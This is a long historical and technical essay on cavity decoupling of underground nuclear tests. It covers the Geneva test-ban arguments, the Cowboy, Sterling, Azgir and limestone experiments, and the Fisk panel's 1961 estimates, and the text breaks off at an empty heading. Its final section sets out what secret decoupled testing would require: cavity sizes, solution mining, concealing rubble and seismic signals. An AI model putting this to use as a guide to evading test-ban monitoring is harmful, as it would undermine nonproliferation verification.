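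Latter and Bethe presented the decoupling theory together in the second week. Jacobson and Stein point out that the pairing was good tactics, because Bethe had openly supported a ban. He had to admit that his calculations from the previous year were "not correct". He later wrote that he felt "deeply embarrassed", because the presentation implied that the Americans thought the Russians capable of cheating on a massive scale.

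Fedorov at first refused to discuss the theory and questioned whether it was covered by any agenda item. When the Americans insisted, his colleagues attacked the physics. Konstantin Gubkin concluded that a big cavity would have essentially no effect on the signal, and Mikhail Sadovsky suggested that the cavity might even strengthen it. Heusinkveld's calculations later showed that very small holes do strengthen the signal, but Latter was describing a far larger hole.

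Accounts differ on whether the Soviet scientists came to accept the theory. Jacobson and Stein report that after several informal meetings they admitted it was valid on paper, but objected that there was no proof it would work in practice. Barth, who worked from the verbatim records, reports only that the Soviets rejected the theory as speculation and an act of faith. Those records might well omit a concession made in a private meeting. Khrushchev acknowledged in a speech on 14 January 1960 that a state might be able to camouflage some underground explosions.

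The experts had very little evidence to settle the matter. The British described some small TNT explosions in cavities, which tended to support the theory. The first American shot in a cavity, part of a series of chemical explosions called Cowboy, took place on 17 December, one day before the meetings ended, and the group never considered it. The group also did not discuss whether anyone could dig a large enough hole, although the Americans had brought a specialist to Geneva and were ready to discuss the question in detail.

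### The quarrel over magnitude and yield

The delegations argued just as hard about tamped explosions, for which the cavity theory was irrelevant. They could not agree on how large a signal a given yield produces. From the Nevada shots Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, derived the relation

$$M = 3.65 + \log_{10} Y$$

where $M$ is the magnitude and $Y$ the yield in kilotons. The Soviet scientists preferred

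$$M = 4.2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y$$

| Yield (kt) | Magnitude, American formula | Magnitude, Soviet formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |

The two lines meet at about 45 kt, so the formulas differ mainly for small tests, which were harder to monitor. The Conference of Experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide exceed the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000. The Soviets put it at 7,400 and then, in their final report, at 3,000.

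The difference of 0.55 in magnitude accounts for a factor of about three in this eightfold gap, going by earthquake estimates for the Soviet Union from the early 1960s. The rest presumably came from disagreements over magnitude scales and different guesses about the number of small earthquakes.

Both sides used much the same records. Yurii Riznichenko, the seismologist who led the Soviet attack on the American analysis, left out the smaller explosions and recalculated some of the magnitudes. He also excluded stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosion, whose readings he considered unreliable. This selection of stations raised the average magnitude of Blanca from 4.8 to 5.1. Romney insisted on using every station. John Tukey, a Princeton statistician in the American delegation, said that other statisticians would look "in a very peculiar way" at anyone who followed the Soviet procedure.

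The Americans did test one disputed point by experiment. The Soviets rejected the Hardtack II data because the American seismographs did not match the 1958 specifications. In the second week, the delegations discovered that the Russian and English texts of those specifications differed. The Americans quickly built a seismograph to fit the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma beside one like those they had used for Hardtack II. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the seismograph built to the Soviet reading was considerably worse at showing the direction of the first motion. The Soviet scientists did not change their position.

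Neither formula seems to fit later data well. For a 1 kt test, the later Nevada relation that Richards and Zavales quote gives a magnitude almost exactly halfway between the two formulas, and their relation for Balapan gives a higher magnitude than even the Soviet formula. The comparison is rough because the magnitude scales may not match, but it suggests that the Americans underestimated how easy it would be to detect a small tamped test at a Soviet site.

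The Soviets also had the better case on earthquakes. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist in the American delegation, told Congress in April 1960 that the uncertainty in the number of small earthquakes was considerably larger than the change Hardtack II had made. He thought Americans had probably overemphasised the issue. The Air Force had overestimated the frequency of small Soviet earthquakes "by a significant factor", as Burr and Montford report, and secrecy delayed discovery of the mistake for several years.

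The working group could agree only on a brief procedural report and an annex on better techniques. Each delegation added its own statement. The British mostly sided with the Americans but did not accept their figures for magnitudes and earthquakes.

### Suspicion on both sides

Each side suspected that the other's scientific arguments were politically motivated. Fedorov brought up the book Latter had written with Teller and asked Fisk why Latter had come: "To help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that?" Soviet delegates alleged that the West wanted to prove a comprehensive ban impossible to monitor. Eisenhower complained of "politically guided Soviet experts", and the American scholar Robert Gilpin wrote in 1962 that the Soviets had used specious arguments to discredit the new data.

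The Soviet suspicion fits the origin of the theory rather well. Teller wanted a loophole and told officials that one existed months before he had a convincing example. His colleagues went through several bad ideas before Latter found a good one.

But it does not fit Bethe. In 1958 he had chaired a government panel that judged a test ban feasible to monitor, and he had told the Conference of Experts that cavities would not work. When he changed his mind, he had to correct himself publicly and hurt a cause he believed in. On the Berkner panel, his estimate of the decoupling factor was more than twice Latter's. The British scientists also accepted the theory, although their government was keen on a ban. Sabotage does not easily explain Latter's conduct either. During the Geneva meetings he discovered one of the more significant improvements in detection, and the Americans presented it immediately.

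Bethe's support covered much less than the opponents of a ban needed. He vouched for a calculation about elastic rock, not for whether the Soviet Union could dig the hole or would want to. He acted in good faith, but his number was wrong. The decoupling factor measured in the Sterling test was far lower, even allowing for the different reference rock. Bethe continued to support a ban after accepting the theory.

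Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet scientists' conduct that they had orders not to accept any finding that made monitoring look harder than it had in 1958. Barth found no evidence in the official records that the scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The Americans were also biased, since they distrusted the Soviet Union and, as Fisk put it, tried to be "as careful and as conservative as we could". There were so few explosions to study that optimists and pessimists could both honestly defend their interpretations.

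### From the threshold proposal to the treaty of 1963

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a phased treaty. It would first ban tests in the atmosphere, under water, underground above seismic magnitude 4.75, and in space as far out as the parties could agree on effective controls. The ban would widen as monitoring improved. This threshold allowed tamped tests of up to about 13 kt by the American formula, but only about 7 kt by the Soviet formula. The Americans expected the threshold to require about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union.

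The threshold applied to the size of the seismic signal, not the yield, so a muffled test that stayed below magnitude 4.75 would have been legal however large the explosion.

The Soviet Union accepted the threshold on 19 March, on condition that all parties also stopped smaller tests during a period of joint research, which it later suggested should last four or five years. Bethe welcomed the offer. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed it, but Eisenhower sided with the other senior officials. On 29 March he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a voluntary moratorium on the smaller tests and left its length open. The administration was thus prepared to give up, at least temporarily, tests that nobody could be sure of detecting, even though its scientists accepted the decoupling theory. By mid-May the main technical questions still open were the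 number of inspections, the length of the moratorium and what would happen when it ended. The leaders might have settled these questions at their summit in Paris, but it collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Talks on a comprehensive ban continued under President Kennedy, but the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The United States lowered its demand from twenty a year to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev would accept no more than three. He wrote later that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. On 5 August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

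Barth traces this exception to the failure of the experts to agree in 1959, but that leaves out how close the diplomats came in the spring of 1960. Jacobson and Stein judge that decoupling affected the Geneva talks even more than the Hardtack II data did. Their judgment has strong support, because most of the American scientists in the working group shared it. Those scientists saw no effective remedy for decoupling, whereas the Hardtack II problem had a partial one. The Berkner panel estimated that more seismometers at each post and better methods of identification would cut the number of unidentified earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt or more from 1,500 a year to 300. Decoupling also gave opponents of a comprehensive ban an argument whose physics Bethe himself had endorsed.

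The idea of leaving underground tests out of the treaty is older than the theory, however. Senator Albert Gore proposed a partial ban in November 1958, before Latter had presented the theory. McCone pressed for one in January 1959 because of the Hardtack II data. Eisenhower offered a ban limited to the atmosphere that April, after the talks had deadlocked over a Soviet demand for a veto on inspections. Some of the resistance to a comprehensive ban had little to do with monitoring. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to test in every environment to stay ahead in weapons technology, and Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have ratified a comprehensive treaty even if Moscow had accepted one.

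The argument over inspections is also hard to explain if decoupling was the main obstacle. Inspectors go where seismometers have recorded something suspicious and might establish that it was an earthquake, but they have nowhere to go if the network has recorded nothing. Six inspections a year would have been hardly better than three against a well-muffled test, yet the talks on a comprehensive ban broke down over a difference of about that size. Decoupling probably hardened the opposition and made a comprehensive ban more difficult to defend in the Senate, but the quarrel over inspections and the wish to keep testing could well have led to the same treaty without it.

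## What have the experiments measured?

The chemical explosions in Louisiana that came too late for the Geneva experts gave the United States its first measurements of decoupling. Nuclear tests in Mississippi and Kazakhstan followed in the 1960s and 1970s. The results confirm that a cavity weakens the seismic signal from an explosion, but the size of the effect depends on the rock, the explosive, the condition of the cavity wall and how analysts make the comparison.

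### Cowboy

The Cowboy team used two spherical cavities, 12 and 30 feet across (3.7 and 9.1 m), about 240 m underground in a salt mine near Winnfield. The charges ranged from 20 to 2,000 pounds. According to *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, the team fired eight shots in the spheres and nine tamped ones for comparison, and recorded them mainly at distances of 4.3 and 6.7 km, at frequencies of 10 to 30 Hz.

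Those frequencies are far too high to reach a distant monitoring station, but they are low for charges this small. Scaled down from Salmon, a tamped 1,000-pound charge would act like a source about 7 m in radius, with a corner frequency of about 90 Hz. So the team was measuring in the range where the simple theory should hold.

Latter reported in March 1960 that a tamped charge produced a signal about 120 times larger than the same charge in a cavity, as long as the salt stayed elastic. Herbst, Werth and Springer got a factor of 100 from the same series of experiments. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities* compared the results with a theoretical prediction of 132 and reported only that the factor was more than 100. Much later, Murphy and colleagues put it at about 70. All of these estimates support the principle of decoupling, but their spread shows that the figure of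 120 is less precise than it looks.

Latter found the overloaded shots more surprising. Some physicists had conjectured that decoupling would disappear once the stress exceeded the elastic limit. The team put 1,000 pounds of explosive in the smaller sphere, which by Latter's reckoning exceeded the elastic condition about 15 times over, and still got a decoupling factor of about 30. The sphere was only slightly damaged, so they used it again for 2,000 pounds, and the decoupling factor fell to roughly 15.

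The other analyses broadly agree. Herbst, Werth and Springer reported factors of 10 and 30 for overloaded cavities. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities* gives a factor of 20 for a gas pressure six times the overburden pressure, about the pressure the gas formula predicts for 2,000 pounds in the smaller sphere. A tester whose cavity is too small therefore loses only part of the benefit.

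### How Latter got to 300 and to 20 kilotons

Cowboy did not measure a factor of 300, because all its charges were in salt. Latter kept that figure from the 1959 prediction and listed a factor of two or three between tamped shots in tuff and in salt as one of the experiment's results. This is circular, because that difference follows from Cowboy only if one assumes the factor of 300 is correct.

Two other figures give it some support. The ground motion near Rainier implies a reduced displacement potential of about 1,060 cubic metres per kiloton for a tamped shot in tuff. Heusinkveld's later figure for salt was about 500, so the difference in rock plausibly accounts for a factor of two.

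Latter applied the same adjustment to the overloaded shots. This raised a factor of 30 in salt to 75 relative to tuff, and the factor for the 2,000-pound shot was about 35. He concluded that a tester could explode 20 kt in a cavity that the elastic rule considered large enough for only 1 or 2 kt, and that the network planned at Geneva would not even detect it. Cavities of that size already existed. With a factor of 75, a 20 kt explosion would produce about the same seismic signal as a tamped shot of 270 tons in tuff, well below the 1 kt that Scoville expected the network to detect.

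This claim goes beyond the evidence. By the volume rule Latter used for nuclear shots, corrected for Cowboy's shallower depth, a 1,000-pound charge was only about five times too large for the smaller sphere, and a 2,000-pound charge about ten times too large. A 20 kt device would be ten times too large for a 2 kt cavity but twenty times too large for a 1 kt cavity, and no Cowboy shot came close to exceeding the rule by a factor of twenty.

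Heusinkveld's model of nuclear explosions in salt is also much less favourable. Exploding 20 kt in such a cavity is equivalent to exploding 1 kt in a hole with a radius of 9 to 12 m, and in the model the signal starts to drop quickly only when that radius exceeds about 10 m. Latter expected nuclear shots to do at least as well as chemical ones, but settling the question would require a nuclear explosion in an overloaded cavity.

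### Salmon and Sterling

The United States fired Salmon, a 5.3 kt shot, in the Tatum salt dome in Mississippi on 22 October 1964. It fired Sterling, a 0.38 kt shot, in the cavity Salmon had made on 3 December 1966. *Salmon, Mississippi, Site*, a fact sheet from the US Department of Energy's Office of Legacy Management, reports that the salt contained all the products of the explosions and that no radioactive material reached the surface.

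*Project Sterling. Project manager's report* calls Sterling the first decoupled underground nuclear detonation. The test was meant to measure the decoupling factor at different frequencies, check the accuracy of the calculations and show what problems come with reusing a cavity. Davis (1968) reports in *Analysis of Ground Motion and Containment, Sterling Event* that the Livermore laboratory had predicted a factor between 20 and 160, depending on how much Salmon had altered the cavity wall.

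Nobody fired a tamped nuclear shot of Sterling's size in the dome, so analysts had to scale down the signal from Salmon, which had 14 times the yield. They would divide by 14 if they assumed that the signal is proportional to yield, but by only about 8.5 if they used the slope of the Nevada magnitude relation, which makes the decoupling factor 1.65 times as large. *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967) also used as a reference the experiment's chemical shot of about 2 tons in the same dome, but that signal has to be scaled up almost 200 times.

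Davis compared records of Salmon and Sterling from two stations, 18 and 32 km away, that had used identical instruments for both shots. He filtered the records into 15 frequency bands and scaled those from Salmon to Sterling's estimated yield of 0.35 kt. Some of his averages follow.

| Frequency (Hz) | Factor, vertical motion | Factor, horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 81 | 42 |
| 1.0 | 150 | 102 |
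| 2.5 | 252 | 285 |
| 4.6 | 227 | 175 |
| 8.4 | 96 | 117 |
| 15.5 | 21 | 33 |
| 29 | 14 | 15 |

The drop at high frequencies matches the theory. The drop below 2 Hz is harder to explain, since a simple step in pressure gives a constant factor at low frequencies. Davis reported that the overall pattern agreed with decoupling theory, which allows for other shapes of pressure pulse. Noise in the faint Sterling record may also have contributed, because it makes the cavity shot look stronger than it was. The individual readings also scatter widely, with the five vertical readings at 0.41 Hz ranging from 48 to 189.

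The apparent reduction also changed with distance. Within about 2 km, where the strongest motion had frequencies of 20 to 80 Hz, the peak ground velocity was roughly 20 times lower than Davis would have expected from a tamped shot. At about 30 km, where most of the high frequencies had died out, it was about 120 times lower. Peak motion alone can therefore give very different reduction factors for the same explosion.

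The usual figure of about 70 comes from a 1968 analysis by Springer and colleagues, who obtained 72. Denny and Goodman re-examined both explosions in *A case study of the seismic source function* (1990) and confirmed the figure. They also found that the cavity weakened surface waves as much as P waves, which answers a question the Berkner panel had left open.

Davis's factor of 100 to 150 at 1 Hz differs from the standard value of 72 by 0.15 to 0.3 in magnitude, which is a fair indication of the uncertainty in the result. Tamped 1 kt shots in Nevada and at Balapan differ by more, about 0.5, so a good calibration of the site would help a monitor more than a better value for Sterling.

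The corrected corner frequency matters more, because the original analysis suggested that Sterling had badly overloaded its cavity. If so, a larger cavity might have muffled the explosion much better, and Sterling's decoupling factor of 72 would have been a poor guide to what a careful tester could achieve. *Sterling revisited* removed most of that concern. Denny and Goodman then calculated that full decoupling in a cavity made by an explosion would give a factor only slightly above 72.

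This still leaves out cavities dug or washed out of undamaged salt. The Department of Defense set off two gas explosions of about 315 tons each in the Salmon cavity in 1969 and 1970. They show that the cavity could be reused, but its walls had already been exposed to the Salmon explosion.

### Why the figures differ

The figures of 300, 120 and 70 are less contradictory than they look, because only the 300 uses tuff as its reference rock and the other two come from tests with different explosives and cavities. Cowboy used small chemical charges in cavities with largely undamaged walls, while Sterling used a nuclear device in salt that the Salmon explosion had cracked.

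Sterling's decoupling factor was 72, while elastic theory gives about 140. One explanation for the gap is that the salt was damaged, as Heusinkveld assumed in his model. Denny and Goodman also found that Sterling resembled an earlier model with slightly weakened salt.

But the tamped shot could be responsible for much of the gap. Denny and Goodman estimated Salmon's reduced displacement potential at about half the earlier value. If the earlier value was close to Heusinkveld's 500 cubic metres per kiloton, the theoretical factor for salt drops from 140 to about 70, and a poor response from the cavity isn't needed to explain the gap. This fits the finding that the cavity behaved almost exactly as the theory predicted. Tamped shots in tuff and salt would also differ by a factor of about four, so a decoupling factor of 72 relative to a tamped shot in salt would correspond to roughly 300 relative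 to one in tuff. Latter's prediction may therefore have been quite good for the comparison he made.

The factor of 300 was a bad comparison for judging Soviet tests because it describes the motion that leaves the source, while what a distant station records also depends on the rock along the way. Murphy and colleagues estimated that a tamped 1 kt explosion in salt at Azgir would have a magnitude of 4.5 or less. The Nevada relation gives 3.9 for the same yield in tuff. So although salt may weaken the tamped source, the signal at a distant station can still be up to four times larger from a tamped shot in Soviet salt than from one in Nevada tuff.

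The National Research Council estimated that a fully decoupled 1 kt shot at Azgir would have a magnitude of 2.4. That is 1.5 units below a tamped 1 kt shot in Nevada, or a factor of about 30. The magnitude scales may not match exactly, but they would have to be off by a whole unit to restore the factor of 300.

The same correction weakens the claim about 20 kt. If a tamped 1 kt shot at Azgir has a magnitude of 4.5, and magnitude rises with yield as it does at Balapan, a tamped 20 kt shot would have a magnitude of about 5.5. Cowboy's factor of 30 for an overloaded cavity would reduce this to 4.0, about the magnitude of a tamped 1 kt test in Nevada. The planned network would have had a reasonable chance of detecting such a shot but would probably have had trouble identifying it.

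### Azgir

The Soviet Union carried out a similar pair of nuclear explosions at Azgir. It fired a tamped shot at a depth of 987 m in a salt dome on 22 December 1971, and a much smaller one in the resulting cavity on 29 March 1976. The 1976 shot was larger than Sterling and only partially decoupled. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* examines the two pairs together. The Soviet decoupling factor appears to be only a quarter of the value predicted from the American nuclear explosions, though it agrees with the smaller American experiments using chemical explosives.

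More damage to the salt near the cavity wall would explain the Soviet result, but it is unclear why this would have happened at Azgir and not in Mississippi. Latter was right that decoupling weakens gradually as the explosion becomes too large for the cavity, but Azgir suggests that it can weaken considerably faster than a tester expects. If decoupling is four times weaker than expected, the magnitude is 0.6 higher. A government trying to keep a test just below a detection threshold would have to allow for that error in advance, because it could not find out how its own cavity behaved without setting off a nuclear explosion in it.

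Another cavity at Azgir did not muffle explosions at all. A tamped 27 kt shot in 1968 left a roughly spherical cavity of 101,000 cubic metres, with a radius of about 29 m. Groundwater then ran in through the hole drilled for the device. Between 1975 and 1979 the Soviet Union set off six nuclear explosions of 0.01 to 0.5 kt in the flooded cavity, mainly to test a way of producing elements heavier than plutonium.

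The same cavity full of air would have decoupled explosions of up to 1.3 kt, according to the scaling from Sterling that Murphy and colleagues use. Distant stations would then not have detected any of the six shots. With water in the cavity, they detected the two largest, of 0.35 and 0.5 kt, at magnitudes between 4.0 and 4.5. *Seismic Source Characteristics of Nuclear Explosions in Water-filled Cavities* (Barker, Murphy and colleagues, 2001) presents evidence that the water strengthened the seismic signal. Water is nearly incompressible, so it passes the shock to the wall instead of cushioning it as air does. A tester who uses a salt dome therefore has to keep water out of the cavity as well as make it large enough.

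### Limestone

In the summer of 1960, a few months after the Geneva experts had parted, the Soviet Union tested the decoupling theory in a uranium mine in Kirghizia (now Kyrgyzstan). The experimenters dug five chambers in hard limestone 290 m underground. Three were spheres with radii of 1.81, 2.88 and 4.92 m, and two were elongated. They fired 12 charges in the chambers and 10 tamped ones, with yields of 0.1, 1 and 6 tons.

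The results became useful to outsiders only in the 1990s, when Russian scientists began publishing them and analyzed the records with Murphy and his American colleagues. The records included peak ground motions from more than 250 points, all within about 250 m of the shots. Only about 30 waveforms survived, and more than half of those broke off after the first half cycle.

The peak motions are good evidence of how large a cavity must be. For charges in the middle of the spheres, the motion per ton of explosive did not depend on cavity size, as elastic theory predicts. The smallest cavity relative to its charge corresponds to a radius of 27 m for 1 kt. Scaling from Sterling would have required about 32 m at that depth, so the limestone seems to have withstood somewhat more pressure than that scaling allows.

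The experiments also tested the effect of a chamber's shape. A charge in the middle of one elongated chamber, 12 m long, 2 m wide and 1 m high, produced about the same peak motion as a charge in a sphere of equal volume. This matters because a tunnel is much easier to dig than a large sphere. Moving the charge close to one end of the long chamber changed the readings only at the nearest instruments. Position mattered more in the largest sphere, where a charge 1 m from the wall had a decoupling factor of only about 10.

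For a 1-ton charge in the middle of the 2.88 m sphere, Murphy and colleagues found a maximum decoupling factor of about 25, at around 75 Hz. They had previously reported 50 because a calibration error had doubled the value. The new figure comes from comparing four recordings of tamped shots with a single usable recording of the cavity shot. The peak displacement on that recording was typical for the test, which is reassuring, but the estimate is still fragile.

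Chemical experiments in a limestone mine near Magdalena, New Mexico, gave decoupling factors of 10 to 70 under comparable conditions. The charges weighed 0.1 to 4 tons, and the chambers measured 2 by 4 by 8.5 m. Gas escaped from the chambers into the main tunnel, so the low-frequency results are uncertain.

Limestone may muffle a nuclear test better than the measured factor of 25 suggests. In computer simulations by Murphy and colleagues, a 1-ton chemical explosion in the 2.88 m sphere had a factor of 25, but a nuclear explosion of the same energy had one of 50 to 60. The match with the chemical measurement supports the model. However, the team had to use strength data from limestone elsewhere, and the model predicted ground velocities that were too high. They concluded that the simulated rock was too strong. No nuclear test has yet confirmed the calculated nuclear factor.

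The simulations also predict that nuclear explosions in salt should decouple better than chemical ones, but by the usual estimates the chemical shots of Cowboy decoupled better than the nuclear shot Sterling. Both results are compatible with the prediction if the damage Salmon did to the cavity wall reduced Sterling's decoupling. If the later estimate of about 70 for Cowboy is right, chemical and nuclear shots decoupled equally well in salt, and the measurements do not show the predicted nuclear advantage.

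Results from small cavities in hard rock may also not apply to larger ones, because a 5 m sphere can fit between fractures that a 30 m sphere would cut across. The Kirghizia tests were too small to measure this effect, since their largest charge was 6 tons.

### Nuclear and chemical tests in tunnels

Two later American nuclear tests, Misty Echo and Mineral Quarry, carried instruments to study partial decoupling. Garbin's *Estimation of partial decoupling of cavity events* treats full decoupling as proven but partial decoupling as only suggested, with possible factors anywhere between 1 and 100. In 1960, Latter had considered the question largely answered, based on two chemical shots in one small sphere.

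On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel at the Nevada test site. NNSA (2026) describes the experiment as a way to improve detection of decoupled explosions, the kind of test that the United States accuses China of conducting in 2020. The announcement does not give the size of the charge, the size of the chamber or a decoupling factor.

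The team used a much wider range of instruments than the early experiments had. Besides seismometers and accelerometers, it used sensors for low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and radioactive tracers to follow the movement of gas. These measurements could show whether a muffled explosion can be detected by other means, even if its seismic signal is small. NNSA plans to use the data to validate its models. Analysts who apply the models to a nuclear test will still have to correct for the difference between chemical and nuclear explosions, which was a factor of two in the Kirghizia simulations.

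### Cavities made by nuclear explosions

Sterling is the best evidence that decoupling works for a nuclear device, but a secret tester could not copy the experiment. Salmon, the explosion that made the cavity, was a tamped nuclear test of 5.3 kt. Under the Nevada relation, a shot of that size has a magnitude of about 4.5, and the magnitude would be higher at a site like Balapan, so the shot would give away the programme before the decoupled test took place.

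The method also requires a first explosion much larger than the one to be hidden. Salmon had 14 times the yield of the explosion its cavity later muffled. At Azgir, the 27 kt shot left a cavity that could have decoupled about 1.3 kt, a ratio of about 21. At these ratios, a state that wanted to hide a 10 kt test would first have to set off a tamped explosion of roughly 140 to 210 kt. It could instead use a cavity left by a test from before the ban, but other governments would know where to look.

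A mined or washed-out cavity would not need a first explosion to create it, and its undamaged walls might muffle a nuclear shot better than Sterling's did. The Cowboy results give some reason to expect this, but the largest Cowboy charge was about 400 times smaller than Sterling. The factors in the table compare cavity shots with tamped shots in the same rock.

| Experiment | Explosive and yield | Rock and depth | Cavity | Decoupling factor | What remains unproven |
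|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy, 1959–60 | Chemical, 20 to 2,000 pounds | Salt, 240 m | Spheres, 1.8 and 4.6 m radius | 70 to 120 if elastic, 10 to 30 if overloaded | Whether the results hold for nuclear explosions thousands of times larger |
| Kirghizia, 1960 | Chemical, 0.1 to 6 tons | Limestone, 290 m | Spheres of 1.8 to 4.9 m radius, and two long chambers | About 25 for a centred 1-ton charge | Whether a nuclear shot would reach 50 to 60, and how large cavities behave in cracked rock |
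| Sterling, 1966 | Nuclear, 0.38 kt | Salt, 828 m | About 17 m radius, made by the 5.3 kt Salmon explosion | About 70 at low frequencies | Whether a tester can make a suitable cavity without an openly detectable nuclear explosion, and whether full decoupling works at several kilotons |
| Azgir, 1976 | Nuclear, larger than Sterling | Salt, 987 m | Made by the 1971 nuclear explosion | About a quarter of the value predicted from American nuclear experience | Why the wall behaved differently from Sterling's, and how well a large enough cavity would have worked |
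| Azgir, 1975–79 | Nuclear, 0.01 to 0.5 kt | Salt, about 585 m | Equivalent to 29 m radius, filled with water | Not decoupled | How the same cavity would have performed when dry |
| Magdalena, New Mexico | Chemical, 0.1 to 4 tons | Limestone | Unsealed chambers, 2 by 4 by 8.5 m | 10 to 70 | How much the escaping gas affected the result |
| Nevada, September 2026 | Chemical, yield not announced | P Tunnel | Size not announced | Not announced | How the measurements carry over to a nuclear explosion |

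## What would a secret test programme in cavities require?

The team that fired Sterling worked openly, in a cavity left by an earlier nuclear test. A government that wanted to break a test ban would have to find suitable rock, dig the cavity unnoticed, keep radioactive gas inside it and predict the seismic signal without a trial shot. It would also have to keep everyone involved quiet, perhaps through several tests. No experiment has combined all these steps, so estimates of how large a test could stay hidden depend partly on measurements and partly on judgement about engineering and secrecy.

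### The Fisk panel of 1961

The new Kennedy administration got an early estimate from a panel under James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva. Its members included Bethe, Panofsky, Scoville and Albert Latter's brother Richard. Fisk sent the panel's report to John McCloy, the president's disarmament adviser, with a letter (*Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*).

The panel estimated how well the control system planned at Geneva would work inside the Soviet Union two, four and six years after construction began. It defined the detection limit as the smallest explosion that the network would have an even chance of locating if the tester chose the site hardest to monitor.

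| Years after the start | Limit for tamped shots (kt) | Limit for decoupled shots (kt) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4–16 | 1,200–4,800 |
| 4 | 0.9–3.3 | 270–1,000 |
| 6 | 0.6–1.8 | 180–560 |

(The published text has "6–1.8" in the last row, but the decoupled figure of 180 shows that the first number should be 0.6.)

The last column is essentially the tamped limit multiplied by Latter's factor of 300. In a footnote, the panel says it assumed this factor "without regard to feasibility and cost of constructing the required cavity". Elsewhere in the report, it thought that existing holes could decouple 3 kt and that engineers could possibly dig a salt cavity 750 feet (229 m) across, enough for 90 kt. It was unsure about anything larger. By the usual rule that cavity volume is proportional to yield at a given depth, 180 kt would need a cavity about 290 m across and 560 kt one of about 420 m. Every figure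 in the last column is therefore at least twice the largest yield for which the panel thought a cavity could possibly be built. When it assessed what the Soviet Union could gain by cheating, it assumed underground tests of no more than 50 kt.

In its section on the cost of evasion, the panel examined such a 50 kt test in a sphere 400 feet (122 m) across and 2,000 feet down. The cavity would be too small for full decoupling, but the panel expected a decoupling factor of about 75, the same figure Latter had derived from the overloaded Cowboy shots. Fisk and his colleagues put the cost at roughly $7 million per shot if three shots shared a hole, and estimated that decoupling would make a test three to five times as expensive. Construction and cover-up would take two to five years under American conditions. Contamination would keep the crew out of the cavity for at least six weeks after each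 shot, but instruments would work about as well as in an ordinary underground test. Explosions small enough to escape detection anyway would not need a cavity.

These estimates were preliminary, as the panel acknowledged, and had changed a lot in two years. In 1959 Berkner's panel had considered washing out a salt cavity of a million cubic metres, about the same volume as the 400-foot sphere. It expected the work to take six months to a year and cost $4 million to $7 million, and the cavity to muffle a 7 kt explosion. By 1961 the estimated construction time and muffled yield had both risen several-fold, although nobody had built such a cavity in the meantime. The higher yield presumably came from Cowboy, whose largest charge was a ton of chemical explosive.

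Neither the cost nor the delay would have stopped a superpower that badly wanted to test. Exposure was a more serious risk, although the panel did not expect American intelligence to give advance warning of the time and precise place of a secret test. It rated the chance of detecting preparations from poor to good. But Soviet planners would not know how much the United States could detect, and the panel thought they would "undoubtedly" credit American intelligence with more than it could do. Fear of exposure could plausibly deter a planner, who has to allow for informants and sensors he doesn't know about. "Undoubtedly" is too strong, though, because a government with good spies might know fairly accurately what its opponent can detect. The panel also reported that, although the Soviet Union could have tested in secret, intelligence did not support the view that it had broken the testing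 moratorium.

### Finding the rock and digging the hole

Salt is the most convenient rock for a large cavity, but many countries have little of it. The National Research Council, citing Leith, reports that salt is widespread in China and Iran, limited in Pakistan and very scarce in India and Israel, with no known deposits in North Korea. The largest known concentration of salt domes lies mostly in Kazakhstan, so Russia lost access to much of it when the Soviet Union broke up. The Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani test sites have no salt thick enough for decoupled testing. A government that wanted a salt cavity would have to work elsewhere, where it could not pass off the activity as routine test-site maintenance.

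Salt regions are also easy to monitor. Oil companies have mapped them. Most have very few earthquakes, and salt miners do not use large explosive charges, so even a faint seismic event would attract attention. Iran is a partial exception because earthquakes occur near some of its salt.

The cheapest way to make a cavity in salt is solution mining, in which operators pump in fresh water and pump out brine. Leith cites an industry rule of thumb that removing a cubic metre of salt takes about seven cubic metres of water. A cavity for a fully decoupled 5 kt explosion, about 73 m across, would therefore take about 1.4 million cubic metres, enough to fill more than 500 Olympic swimming pools. Finding that much water would be difficult in the dry parts of Iran, Pakistan, India and northwestern China, and operators would also have to dispose of the brine. Satellite images could reveal the pumps and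 tanks, which are plainly visible at Bryan Mound, where the United States stores part of its oil reserve.

The operators would then have to replace the brine with air, since an explosion in a liquid-filled cavity is not muffled. The storage industry strongly discourages emptying large caverns because they may collapse. Nobody is known to have fired a decoupled nuclear shot in a cavity made by solution mining.

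Hard rock is far more common than salt, but digging in it is slower and more expensive. Leith judged that a spherical cavity for more than 1 kt would require skills that few countries have. He assumed a radius of 20 m for 1 kt, but Murphy later concluded that hard rock needs nearly the same radius as salt, about 25 m. This doubles the volume, so by the Council's reckoning the serious difficulties begin at half a kiloton. Digging a sphere of that size also produces about 170,000 tonnes of rubble, which satellite photographs might show. Radar satellites can also measure slight movements of the ground above a growing cavity.

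Such signs are suspicious only if they look out of place. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) acknowledges that techniques exist for hiding excavated material, and a working mine would innocently explain trucks and shafts. Blasting at the mine would provide much less cover. Miners fire large blasts as a rapid sequence of small charges, which produces a different seismic record from a single explosion. Analysts can also compare any new signal with those from years of routine blasts. The Council estimated that even the largest routine blasts could hide a tamped nuclear explosion of only about 20 to 60 tons, so a larger test would still need a cavity.

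### Keeping the hole open and the gas inside

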